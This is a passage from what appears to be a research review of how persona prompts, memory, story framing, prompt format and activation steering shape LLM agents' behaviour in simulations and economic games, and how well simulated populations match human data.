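Over longer periods, an agent's own history can influence it about as much as its persona. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues reported this in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (November 2026). They put fifty personas running on Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from February 2026, in a simulated world with three social media platforms. The agents had no task and decided whom to contact and what to record in a memory that persisted between turns.

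In one run, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. At regular intervals they copied the agents' persona prompts and memories and tested the copies outside the simulation, so the testing did not affect the run. They could then combine one agent's persona with another's memory and compare the result with both originals on 105 behavioural measures.

They expressed the results as distances from the centre of the ordinary agents, scaled so that the authoritarian agent's most distant result was 1.

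| Persona | Memory | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

Across 20 ordinary agents, transplanting either the donor's memory or its persona moved the recipient about 60 percent of the way to the donor. Memory had a slightly larger effect than persona in 15 of the 20 pairs. All the pairs used the same authoritarian donor, so the relative effects of memory and persona might differ with another donor.

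The memory transplant doesn't isolate the effect of experience, because the donor's persona had already influenced what the donor did and wrote down. A memory full of authoritarian remarks partly works as a second persona prompt. Still, the transplanted memory changed the agent's behaviour even when the agent had an ordinary persona prompt.

Alisch and colleagues also swapped two agents' memories and conversation histories, left their personas in place, and restarted the simulation. The authoritarian agent had gone silent before the swap. The ordinary agent that received its history took no actions in the next 24 hours, compared with 49 in an otherwise identical run without the swap. The authoritarian agent became active again with the ordinary agent's history, but took only four actions.

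A swap of histories between two active agents had a more striking effect. One agent sent 1,148 messages to others after receiving the history of the other, Leonard, compared with 53 without the swap, and 37 percent of the 1,148 went to Leonard's regular contacts. Swapping only the two agents' persona prompts changed their activity levels about as much as swapping their histories. But it hardly changed their choice between public posts and private messages, whereas swapping histories had moved that choice most of the way to the donor's. These live tests involved only a few agents. Language models also tend to continue the pattern of the text they are given, so the conversation history may have mattered more than the memory.

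A persona prompt therefore doesn't fix the behaviour of an agent that keeps a long record of its past. Most persona panels would not reveal this, because each run starts without a history. A researcher who runs the same persona a hundred times in a one-round game learns how it plays its first round, but not how it would play its hundredth. Even when a persona does change over a long run, the change may not be an improvement. The ordinary agent that fell silent had no incentive to do so, and was continuing a history that was not its own.

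## Which parts of a persona prompt change behaviour

Alisch and colleagues found that swapping an agent's whole persona prompt changes what it does, but this doesn't show which words in the prompt matter. We need to know that to predict what happens when payoffs change, because a phrase that works by naming a move will have the same effect, while a phrase that gives the character a goal may lead to a different move.

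### Three accounts of how a description works

A persona description could work by naming an action, so that the model picks whichever option best matches the words. A persona that "loves a good chat" would then talk whenever talking is an option. The description could also evoke a stereotype, so that the model does what such a person usually does in that setting in its training text. Or it could set a goal, so that the model picks the move that best achieves it.

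In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, all three accounts predict that a generous persona will choose "Cooperate". Their predictions differ in Nakajima's label-swap game, where "Defect" gives the partner more points. A persona with the goal of helping its partner should switch to "Defect", but one that matches words to options should stay with "Cooperate". All sixteen GPT-4.1 personas stayed with "Cooperate".

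The accounts also make different predictions about other changes.

| Change | Words name an action | Words call up a stereotype | Words set a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payoffs make a different move serve the goal | Same move | New move only if it is typical of such a character | New move |
| New story, same payoffs | Same move | Behaviour follows the story | Same move |
| Concrete wording becomes abstract | Effect weakens | Effect survives if the type is still recognisable | Effect survives |

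A single prompt may name an action in one phrase and state a goal in the next, so it can work in more than one way. Only the account in which the persona pursues a goal predicts that it will respond to incentives in situations unlike those in the training text.

### The same persona in different stories

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three games with the same structure but different stories. The player investigates a disease outbreak on an island, a computer fault in a company, or a diamond theft in a mansion. Each game has four stages and the same four kinds of action: reading a document, talking to a character, running a test and moving to another place. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B played 1,890 sessions in total, using ten personas that described learning styles, such as reading carefully or learning through conversation. These models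 date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind today's best.

The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. In all three models, agents talked most in the disease game, read most in the computer game and ran the most tests in the theft game. This fits the stereotype account, with stereotypes coming from the setting as well as the character. Wang and colleagues predicted in advance that a fourth game, set in a kitchen, would produce more talking than the average of the first three, because text about cooking often describes people working together. Talking made up 21 percent of actions in the kitchen game, compared with an average of 18 percent in the first three.

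The ratio of 5 to 31 depends on the researchers' choice of stories and personas, and more extreme personas would have reduced it. Within a single story, the personas mattered a great deal. In the disease game on Llama, some never succeeded and others always did.

Wang and colleagues argue that the story-driven habits were not sensible adaptations, because talking more in the disease game and testing more in the theft game were associated with lower success in two of the three models. However, an agent that is already stuck may keep asking questions, so the lower success could have caused the talking rather than resulted from it. In the computer game, agents that read more did better.

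Most personas did not carry over from one story to another. A classifier trained to recognise the ten personas from their behaviour was right 32 percent of the time within the same game. In a different game, it was right 10.4 percent of the time, about the same as the 10 percent expected from guessing.

The personas that did carry over had what Wang and colleagues call behavioural anchors, which are behaviours that differ from the average in the same direction in every game. The persona who prefers learning through conversation talked more than average in every game, while the one who focuses on "overall concepts" had no consistent pattern. Across the 30 pairs of model and persona, the number of anchors explained 65 percent of the variation in consistency. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because, given how anchors are defined, a persona with many of them is almost bound to score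 as consistent.

Better evidence comes from rewriting the sociable persona's description to replace "conversation" and "discussion" with phrases such as "collaborative epistemic exchange", while keeping roughly the same meaning. On GPT-4o, this lowered the persona's consistency score, an average correlation between games, from 0.22 to 0.01. The persona still talked slightly more than average in all three games, but much less than before. A similar rewrite of a persona that covers every source lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.37.

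These results favour the action account over the goal account, because a model that had inferred the character's goal should have pursued it under either description. But the abstract version is also jargon that few people would use to describe anyone, so it may have weakened the stereotype too. The number of action words in a description did not reliably predict which personas would carry over. The persona who skims and moves on quickly was the second most consistent, although its description had no action words.

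The researchers also told GPT-4o to make at least 60 percent of its actions reading, talking or testing. The required action became more common in eight of nine cases, but its share still varied by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories. None of these experiments changed the payoff for any action, so they show how personas respond to a setting, not to an incentive.

### The same goal in three formats

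If a persona prompt sets a goal, its layout shouldn't affect behaviour. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* with a persona told to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns it can exploit in its opponent's play and stay competitive. They wrote this persona as two sentences of prose, as a bulleted list and as a small table, and had each version play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

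When two copies of the prose persona played each other on GPT-5.2, they cooperated in 98 percent of rounds, compared with 23 percent for two copies of the bulleted persona. The next table shows the absolute change in cooperation, in percentage points, for each change of format. The figures for scripted opponents are averages over tit-for-tat, a random player, a constant cooperator and a constant defector.

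| Model | Prose to bullets, against a copy | Prose to bullets, scripted opponents | Prose to table, against a copy | Prose to table, scripted opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75 | 27 | 1 | 59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 32 | 14 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 | 7 | 36 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

The 75-point gap overstates how much the format changed a single player's decisions. When both players use the same format, one early defection can provoke another, and a small difference grows over ten rounds. Testing a model against itself can also hide an effect. Changing the format from prose to a table made almost no difference when GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, but it caused a 59-point shift against scripted opponents.

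The three versions also differ slightly in wording, but the bulleted list and the table share most of their phrases, and two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 97 percent of rounds when given the table. The likely cause is therefore the layout or the table's row labels, such as "Goal". None of the three accounts predicts such an effect. The prompt's form changed behaviour while the incentives stayed the same, as with Nakajima's reworded sentence about another round.

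Against an opponent that always cooperates, a player earns 3 points a round by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so a persona that wants to maximise its payoff should defect throughout. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same simulations, reports that the table persona earned 2.00 points a round more than the prose persona against this opponent. Although both formats stated the same goal, this is the largest gap possible, so the table persona must have defected in every round while the prose persona cooperated in every round, giving up 20 points over the game.

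### Translating traits into moves

Ordinary persona descriptions rarely mention maximising a payoff, so a model playing a game has to work out what being cautious or being a retired intelligence officer implies for its next move. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) studied this step using PERIL, a board game similar to Risk in which players try to conquer a map.

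The researchers selected fifty varied personas, each a one-line description. Before the game, each persona received weights for a list of simple rules, such as attacking only with at least twice as many units as the defender. During play, a program picked moves at random in proportion to these weights, so the personas did not choose moves themselves. In the direct method, the model read the persona description and the list of rules and set the weights itself. In the questionnaire method, the model responded in character to statements such as "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions," and the researchers' scoring key converted the responses into weights.

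Another model rated how strategic each persona sounded. On GPT-4o, this rating correlated with skill at the game at 0.49 and 0.40 in two tournaments with the questionnaire, but at only 0.08 and 0.05 with the direct method. Results were mostly similar for Mistral Small and Llama 4 Maverick, but the pattern was weaker for the small Llama 3 8B. In one questionnaire tournament, a geopolitical strategist came first and a young child laughing at a street performer came last, but a person afraid of throwing things away came fifth.

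Licato and colleagues conclude that a persona prompt alone may not produce substantially different decisions, but their data suggest a narrower conclusion. The rankings from the two direct tournaments on GPT-4o correlated at 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the two questionnaire tournaments. The direct method therefore produced lasting differences between players, but these had little to do with the traits in the descriptions. The questionnaire helped because its statements were close to both the character's preferences and the available moves, and the researchers' scoring key converted the answers into play. But a player whose weights stay the same for a whole game can't respond to anything that happens in it.

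Chess players already use words such as "aggressive" to describe how someone plays. *Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?* reports a test of 199 positions under four prompts: neutral, aggressive, defensive and beginner materialist (a player who focuses on winning pieces). Testing separate positions prevents one different move from changing every later position, as it would in a whole game. The aggressive persona's move matched the neutral prompt's 26 percent of the time, the defensive persona's 17 percent and the materialist's 29.5 percent.

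To interpret those figures, we would need to know how often the neutral prompt produces the same move on a second run, because many positions have several reasonable moves. The direction of the changes is more informative. The aggressive persona scored highest on a measure of attacking play and produced weaker moves than the neutral prompt, as the word "aggressive" suggests. The defensive persona produced the best moves overall, with 70.5 percent rated good or better, which its description doesn't imply.

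*LUDOBENCH* (2026), a study of the board game Ludo, found weaker effects, with most personas moving play only slightly in the intended direction. The "greedy" persona had the strongest effects, probably because its prompt gave it a concrete aim, advancing toward home. That fits the goal account, but "advance toward home" describes a move as well as a goal. When told to "play safely", a Claude Haiku model captured a piece instead of moving to safety 88 percent of the time, up from 66 percent. This is the opposite of the instruction's plain meaning, unless the model regarded removing an opponent's piece as the safer choice.

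### Rich and poor gamblers

A gambling experiment on GPT-4.1 seems to offer a clearer test of whether personas follow stereotypes or goals. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) gave the model one of three personas and let it play a slot machine for up to 50 rounds. A win paid back twice the bet. The chance of winning was 50 percent on one machine and 35 percent on another, and on a third it rose after each loss. The model did not know the odds.

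| Persona | Starting balance | Stated goal | Average rounds played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 |
| Middle | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 |

Dubedy interprets this pattern using prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when they are ahead of it and seek risk when they are behind. Being poor is not the same as facing a loss, so the theory's prediction depends on the poor persona's reference point. If the persona regards $50 as less than it needs, continuing to gamble fits the theory. If its reference point is the $50 it starts with, the theory predicts that it will turn down an even bet, because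 losses weigh more than equal gains.

Dubedy also concedes that the model may only be completing a stereotype of how rich and poor people behave, and that the data make it hard to tell this apart from a learned version of the theory. An even simpler explanation is that the model followed its instructions, since the prompts told the rich persona to avoid risk and the poor one to take risks. Dubedy correctly replies that the prompts did not specify how long to play or how much to bet, but a model that followed the stated goals would still produce the same ordering.

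A researcher could separate these explanations by giving every persona the same balance and combining both "rich" and "poor" with each goal. If the poor persona stopped early when told to preserve its wealth, the goal would be driving its behaviour, whereas if it kept gambling, the stereotype would be.

The poor persona may have had a goal, but it made little use of the evidence about whether gambling served that goal. On the 35 percent machine, each dollar bet returns 70 cents on average, so the persona's typical bet of $6.74 would lose about $2 a round. A character who wanted to improve its finances should become more wary as the losses mounted. Yet across all three machines, the persona's reported estimate of the risk hardly changed between the first round and the fiftieth. The model also rated the even machine and the 35 percent machine only about 6 points apart for fairness, on a 100-point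 scale.

### Changing altruism inside the model

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without changing the prompt. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as activations. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, looked for a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to altruism in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. They had the model answer fifty moral dilemmas under instructions to be altruistic and again under instructions to be selfish. If Pᵢ and Nᵢ are the average activations for the i-th pair of answers, the altruism vector is

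x = average of (Pᵢ − Nᵢ).

While the model played a game, they added a multiple of this vector to the activations a in layer 20 of 28, giving

a + βx.

A positive β pushes the model towards altruism, and a negative one pushes it away.

In the dictator game, where one player decides how to split $100 with someone who has no say, the model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at β = 3. Instructions in the prompt to be altruistic also moved the activations in the direction of x, so a persona prompt may work partly through the same pattern. Instructions to be selfish barely changed the activations. Steering away from altruism was similarly unreliable, and the model offered more when β fell below −2.

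Steering adds no words to the prompt, so these results count against the idea that a persona works only by matching its words to the options. It is less clear whether the vector represents a goal, because steering also changed how the model wrote. The word "kind" appeared about once per answer at β = 3 and almost never without steering. The model may have imitated how generous people write and picked a large number to match.

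Varying how much the recipient gets for each dollar given would help show whether a model cares about the recipient or is only imitating a generous style. A model that cared should generally give more when the recipient gets $3 per dollar than when they get 10 cents, while a model that was only imitating the style would have no reason to. Sun and Zhang tested six games but did not vary the incentives within them.

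A separate vector, built from the model's expectations of other players, changed the model's predictions about them more than the altruism vector did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the sensible response to a higher δ depends on what a player expects from the partner, so two personas with the same goals could respond differently if their descriptions imply different levels of trust.

### When words and choices part

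Sun and Zhang also built a vector for forgiveness and tested it in a trust game with a partner who had betrayed the model before. Another model rated the steered answers as more forgiving. But the steered model sent the partner less money, explaining that a small transfer of around $30 was a careful way to rebuild confidence.

Questionnaires can mislead in a similar way. *Interpolative Decoding* (Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model a description of its level on one of five standard personality traits, along with some sample answers. The model's answers to new questions matched the intended level well, with correlations from 0.69 for openness to 0.83 for conscientiousness and extraversion. But a persona described as orderly can agree that it likes to tidy up by doing little more than repeating its description. In PERIL, GPT-4o personas gave questionnaire answers that reflected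 their traits, but the same personas did not express those traits when they set the weights directly.

Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, found a gap between reasons and choices in the ultimatum game. A proposer either splits €40 evenly or keeps €32 and offers €8 to a responder. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The researchers tested 17 open models with up to 20 billion parameters, using five personas that ranged from cooperative to ruthlessly selfish.

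Proposers with the least selfish persona offered an even split 91 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for those with the most selfish. Responders' acceptance of the €8 offer changed much less, rising from 69 percent with the least selfish persona to 92 percent in the middle of the range, then falling to 75 percent with the most selfish. But their explanations became steadily more selfish. Across both roles, the share of explanations mentioning fairness fell from 89 to 9 percent. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models' words followed the persona without a matching change in motivation.

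Alternatively, different goals may have led to the same choice. A selfish responder should accept because €8 is better than nothing, and a responder who avoids harming others has reason to accept because rejecting would cost the proposer €32. A flat acceptance rate is therefore compatible with the goal account. However, it is hard to explain on that account why the most selfish persona turned down the money a quarter of the time. In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 behaved in an even more all-or-nothing way than the open models.

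The researchers then rewrote the personas for five of the models to spell out what each level of selfishness meant for the payoffs. The correlation between selfishness and accepting the offer changed from −0.29 to +0.46, so these models could connect a trait to a payoff when the prompt explained the link. But such a prompt partly supplies the answer by stating how the character treats particular payoffs. A correct choice therefore shows that the model can follow the description, and gives little evidence of how the persona would treat a payoff that the description doesn't cover.

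## How persona populations compare with human populations

A simulated population can match a human one in its averages, in its spread, or person by person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. If a model's predictions of how a thousand real people answered one question were shuffled so that each went to the wrong person, the average and spread would stay the same, but the predictions would no longer match individuals. Of 52 studies that used simulated answers, 35 checked only averages, 11 also checked distributions, and six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions. None of these matches guarantees that the simulated population would react to an intervention as the human one would.

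### Human averages without personas

A model can come fairly close to human averages without personas. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) builds on an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played single-round games. Players always earned 10 points each for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. The temptation payoff ranged from 5 to 15 and the sucker's payoff from 0 to 10, giving 121 games. Some were Prisoner's Dilemmas, and in others cooperating was the better move. The researchers had three small open models from 2024 play each game 20 times. The table shows how closely the models' cooperation rates across the games correlated with people's rates and with the Nash equilibrium, the game-theoretic prediction.

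| Source of cooperation rates | Correlation with people | Correlation with Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.78 | 1 |

Only Llama clearly came closer to human cooperation rates than the theory did. Its rates still typically differed from the human ones by about 18 percentage points, but its average behaviour responded to payoffs in a roughly human way.

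When Llama had to answer in one word, its choices looked almost random. The human pattern appeared after the researchers rewrote the instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and used Qwen to discard answers with logical errors. The human results were already public by then, so the predictions the researchers registered for 320 further games, which no human had played, will be a better test.

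The people in Barcelona also show how an average can arise from a mixture of rules. The original experimenters sorted them into five types:

| Type | Share (%) | Cooperates when |
|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30 | the sucker's payoff is at least as high as the temptation |
| Pessimist | 21 | the sucker's payoff is above 5 |
| Optimist | 20 | the temptation is below 10 |
| Trustful | 17 | always |
| Undefined | 12 | no clear pattern |

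If the undefined players flip coins, 23 percent of this population cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma (the trustful players and half of the undefined ones). In a game with a sucker's payoff of 9 and a temptation of 6, 94 percent cooperate. Most of these people follow rules that depend on the payoffs rather than fixed habits. A bare model could match both rates by changing one probability, without containing any of these player types. Cera Palatsi and colleagues say they aimed to match only the averages.

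Human averages are harder to match after several rounds of a game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve open models with published human results. In a ten-round public goods game, first-round contributions fell within the accepted margin of the human average for eight of the eleven models tested. None matched human contributions at the end of the game, when people give less than they did at the start. The first-round agreement may not mean much, because people start by giving about half their tokens, and half is an obvious number to pick.

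Bin Tareaf also changed the incentives in an ultimatum game, giving the responder 40 points out of 100 for rejecting an offer instead of nothing. A responder who wants the most points should therefore reject offers below 40. Given a fixed range of offers from 10 to 50, only one model set its threshold for accepting at 40, and it was the only one trained specifically to reason. Two others moved their threshold part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three never had a threshold. An overall rejection rate would not have shown these differences, because it depends on which offers come up.

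### The same cooperation from different rules

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared LLM agents with human players on averages, spread and decision rules in a single game. The human data came from an experiment in which players in a network repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect, with each choice applying to all their neighbours. The experiment placed 625 players on a regular lattice, with four neighbours each, and 604 in an uneven network, with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. A player earned 7 points from each neighbour when both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. This is slightly milder than the usual prisoner's dilemma because a player facing a defector earns the same by cooperating as by defecting.

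The researchers ran nine open models on the lattice and kept the one closest to the human data, a version of Llama 4 from 2025. Part of the good fit therefore comes from selection, and the other models produced very different levels of cooperation. Llama 4 reproduced the early fall and later levelling off in cooperation, as well as the similarity between the two networks. On the lattice, its cooperation over time had a correlation of 0.61 with people's, but the correlation for changes from one round to the next was only 0.28.

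The next table gives the average cooperation rate and the spread, measured as the standard deviation of the players' individual rates. In the "changing" conditions, the experimenters reshuffled everyone's neighbours each round.

| Network | Average, people | Average, Llama 4 | Spread, people | Spread, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Lattice, changing | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
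| Uneven, fixed | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Uneven, changing | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

Llama 4 agents varied less than people in every condition, though only slightly less in the uneven network with fixed neighbours. Qwen3 32B agents also varied less than people. When neighbours were reshuffled, people varied more and agents varied less. One possible reason is that people brought different personalities to the game, while the agents had nearly identical prompts and differed mainly in their surroundings.

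Three short backstories made no significant difference. One described every agent as a high-school student, another gave the agent's gender, and the third did both. This is weak evidence about personas in general, because a sentence that every agent receives can hardly make the agents differ from one another, and none of the backstories mentioned a trait relevant to cooperation.

The agents differed from people more in how they reacted to neighbours than in how much they cooperated on average. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues estimated a player's chance of cooperating given the player's own last move and the share of neighbours who had just cooperated. On the fixed lattice, the agents' chance differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points after the player had cooperated and 22 points after the player had defected. After a defection, a larger share of cooperating neighbours shifted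 the agents' chance of cooperating in the opposite direction from people's.

Different rules can produce the same average because cooperation after cooperating and cooperation after defecting can offset each other. Ignore the neighbours for a moment, and let a player cooperate with probability a after cooperating and b after defecting. In the long run the player cooperates at the rate

x = b / (1 − a + b).

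Suppose a player cooperates with probability a after cooperating and probability b after defecting. If a = b = 0.3, the player cooperates in 30 percent of rounds, and each move is independent of the last. A player with a = 0.65 and b = 0.15 also cooperates in 30 percent of rounds, but makes long runs of the same move. The Llama 4 agents on the lattice looked more like the first player. They repeated their last move 58 percent of the time, and a player who cooperates at random 29 percent of the time would do so 59 percent of the time (0.29² + 0.71²). People repeated their last move 64 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for a random player with the same average cooperation rate.

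Some of the original participants may have played without any strategy, so the researchers replaced 20 percent of the agents with players who chose at random. On the lattice, the correlation of round-to-round changes rose from 0.28 to 0.47, and the 39-point gap after cooperation shrank to 25 points, but the average error over time got slightly worse. That error was smallest when 60 percent of the players were random, presumably because random players cooperate half the time, which raised an average cooperation rate that had been too low. A mostly random population is not a plausible model of people, so average error is not a good basis for choosing a population.

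### Polarised and narrow at once

Llama 4's narrow spread seems hard to reconcile with Nakajima's experiment, in which the cooperation rates of sixteen GPT-4.1 personas varied at least as widely as people's. Part of the difference comes from the prompts, which gave Nakajima's personas contrasting traits. But personas can also differ widely on one choice and still have very little variety overall. If half of a hundred personas cooperated, gave money away, trusted strangers and avoided risk, and the other half did none of these things, every yes-or-no task would show the largest possible spread even though the panel contained only two kinds of persona.

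In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed measures to detect persona collapse, their term for the tendency of many different persona prompts to yield a narrow range of behaviour. They wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and had eight models, four general-purpose and four built for role-play, answer a 44-question personality test in character. They treated each persona's answers as a point in a 44-dimensional space and compared these points with those of 2,058 Americans.

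Their first measure, coverage, is the share of human points that have at least one persona nearby, where "nearby" means no farther than a set number of the person's closest human neighbours. The second, uniformity, tests for clumps. Let A be the total distance from randomly placed probes to the nearest persona, and B the total distance from an equal number of personas to their nearest fellow persona. Then

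H = A / (A + B).

For points scattered at random, H is about 0.5. If the personas sit in tight clumps with empty space between them, A is large and B is small, so H approaches 1.

Complexity, the third measure, estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in. Doubling the search radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, and quadruples it if they lie on a plane. The growth rate therefore gives the number of dimensions. Complexity is needed because coverage can be high even when the answers vary in too few directions. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a single line passes close enough to the human points to reach a coverage of 0.89.

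The table shows five of the eight models. Fidelity is the correlation between the trait level a persona was supposed to have (low, neutral or high) and its score on the test. The gap is the difference between the average scores of "high" and "low" personas, divided by the standard deviation within those groups.

| Population | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity | Fidelity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
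| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| CoSER-Llama 8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a gap above 6, so the models that followed their personas most faithfully also exaggerated the differences between those personas. Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between human groups. That comparison is too harsh, because the human groups weren't selected for the trait. If you split people into thirds by a normally distributed trait, the top and bottom thirds would differ by about 4, which is still well below the gaps of 6 to 14.

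The same result shows that the personas can be both polarised and too similar. Scores on the test run from 1 to 5, so two groups can differ by at most 4 points. Qwen3 32B's gap of 13.7 standard deviations is therefore possible only if the standard deviation within a group is no more than about 0.3 points. Its "high" and "low" personas were far apart, but the personas within each group gave nearly the same answers.

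As the researchers increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, coverage and complexity grew slowly and stayed far below the human values. Further training for role-play made the results worse in both cases they examined. CoSER-Llama, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on literary characters, answered "3" to 84 percent of the personality questions. On a set of moral dilemmas, though, it had the highest complexity of all eight models, so a model that collapses on one task may not collapse on another.

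High complexity can also come from noise. MiniMax-M2-Her gave the most complex personality answers, but they mostly lay outside the human range. When it wrote three self-introductions for each persona, 83 percent of the variation in style was between texts by the same persona. Some of the human complexity is probably noise too, because people answer questionnaires inconsistently. The 1,144 personas were invented combinations of attributes from many countries, so even a perfect model would not have reproduced an American sample exactly.

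Xiao and colleagues did not test GPT, Claude or Gemini. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on a much stronger model. Its revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5, from 2026, to simulate 1,052 American adults. When Claude was given only each person's demographics, a single underlying dimension accounted for 43 percent of the variation in its survey answers, compared with 14 percent among the people themselves, and the spread on individual questions was 70 percent of the human spread. When the prompt included each person's interview and survey answers, the single dimension accounted for 24 percent of the variation, and the spread rose to 87 percent of the human one. Personas therefore collapse in a frontier model too, but much less when it has more information about each person.

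### Matching particular people

Testing how well a model predicts individuals' answers requires a baseline, because a model can score well without using any information about the person. If most people answer "agree", predicting "agree" for everyone will usually be right. Ahn and colleagues compared published simulations with a predictor that gives everyone the average answer of the other participants. This predictor scored higher than the language model in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In one of the four, from the GPT-3 study by Argyle and colleagues that introduced silicon sampling, the average answer scored 76.6 and GPT-3 scored 75.3.

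This helps explain a disagreement about "digital twins", which are simulations of specific people. The original evaluation of the Twin-2K-500 dataset reported that its twins were 72 percent accurate, or 88 percent as accurate as people repeating their own answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins of the same participants largely failed to mimic them in new studies. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the original evaluation, the twins reached 89 percent of people's own consistency, but using the average answer instead reached 93 percent, so the twins' high score did not show that they could tell people apart.

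The Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, which let Ahn and colleagues split the differences between people's answers into three parts. The first is a person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others. The second is specific to the person and the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The third is noise, which changes from one occasion to the next.

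| Part of the variation between people | Share (%) | Portion GPT-4.1 mini recovered |
|---|---|---|
| General tendency of the person | 6.4 | about a third |
| Specific to person and question | 54.8 | about a tenth |
| Noise | 38.8 | – |

The second part, which is specific to each person and question, matters most for incentives. Suppose the two questions are the same game at a low and a high δ. Person i's difference from the average at high δ, minus their difference from the average at low δ, equals Δᵢ minus the average response. A simulation must therefore get this part right to predict who responds more than others. Ahn and colleagues were not studying incentives, so their figure of one-tenth may not apply here, but it gives little reason for confidence that a simulation would get this part right.

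More detailed personas did improve predictions a little. With an empty persona, GPT-4.1's predictions accounted for 0.1 percent of the differences between people in another of the datasets. This rose to 2.2 percent with demographics and 4.4 percent with a full record of earlier surveys. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's answers widened the spread of its predictions from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but the personas matched individuals less well, with recovery of the person-and-question part falling by more than half.

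Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Pay What LLM Wants*, found the reverse. They simulated 522 real Koreans in their thirties, using 65 facts about each, from education to taste in art. The participants had said whether they would attend a concert and an exhibition at the regular price, whether they would attend if they could pay what they wanted, and how much they would then pay. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B, from 2024 and 2025. As each model went through the questions, the researchers gave it either its own earlier answers or the person's real ones. Using the real answers raised the share of concert prices that Qwen predicted exactly from 10 to 34 percent, but its prices also became more tightly clustered.

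Choi and colleagues conclude that the models did reasonably well for the group and poorly for individuals. No model got every answer right for more than 4.6 percent of people, but that criterion is very strict. It includes exact prices, and nobody checked how often the participants would have given the same answers again. The two yes-or-no questions are a fairer test. They ask about the same event at the regular price and at a price the person chooses, so they come close to measuring a response to price. When the models worked from their own earlier answers, they got both questions right for 33 to 54 percent of people.

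The group-level results also look weaker on inspection. The researchers estimated how each personal characteristic affected people's willingness to attend and pay, then checked whether the simulated effects had the same sign. When the models worked from their own answers, 55 to 66 percent of the signs agreed, compared with about 50 percent from guessing. Agreement reached 72 to 86 percent only when the models could see real answers.

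Park and colleagues had much more information about each person. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours, and the participants also filled in surveys and played five economic games for money. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different parts of this material and asked it to predict answers it had not seen. The table shows its accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, and its average error in the games on a scale from 0 to 1.

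| Basis of the prediction | Survey accuracy (%) | Error in games |
|---|---|---|
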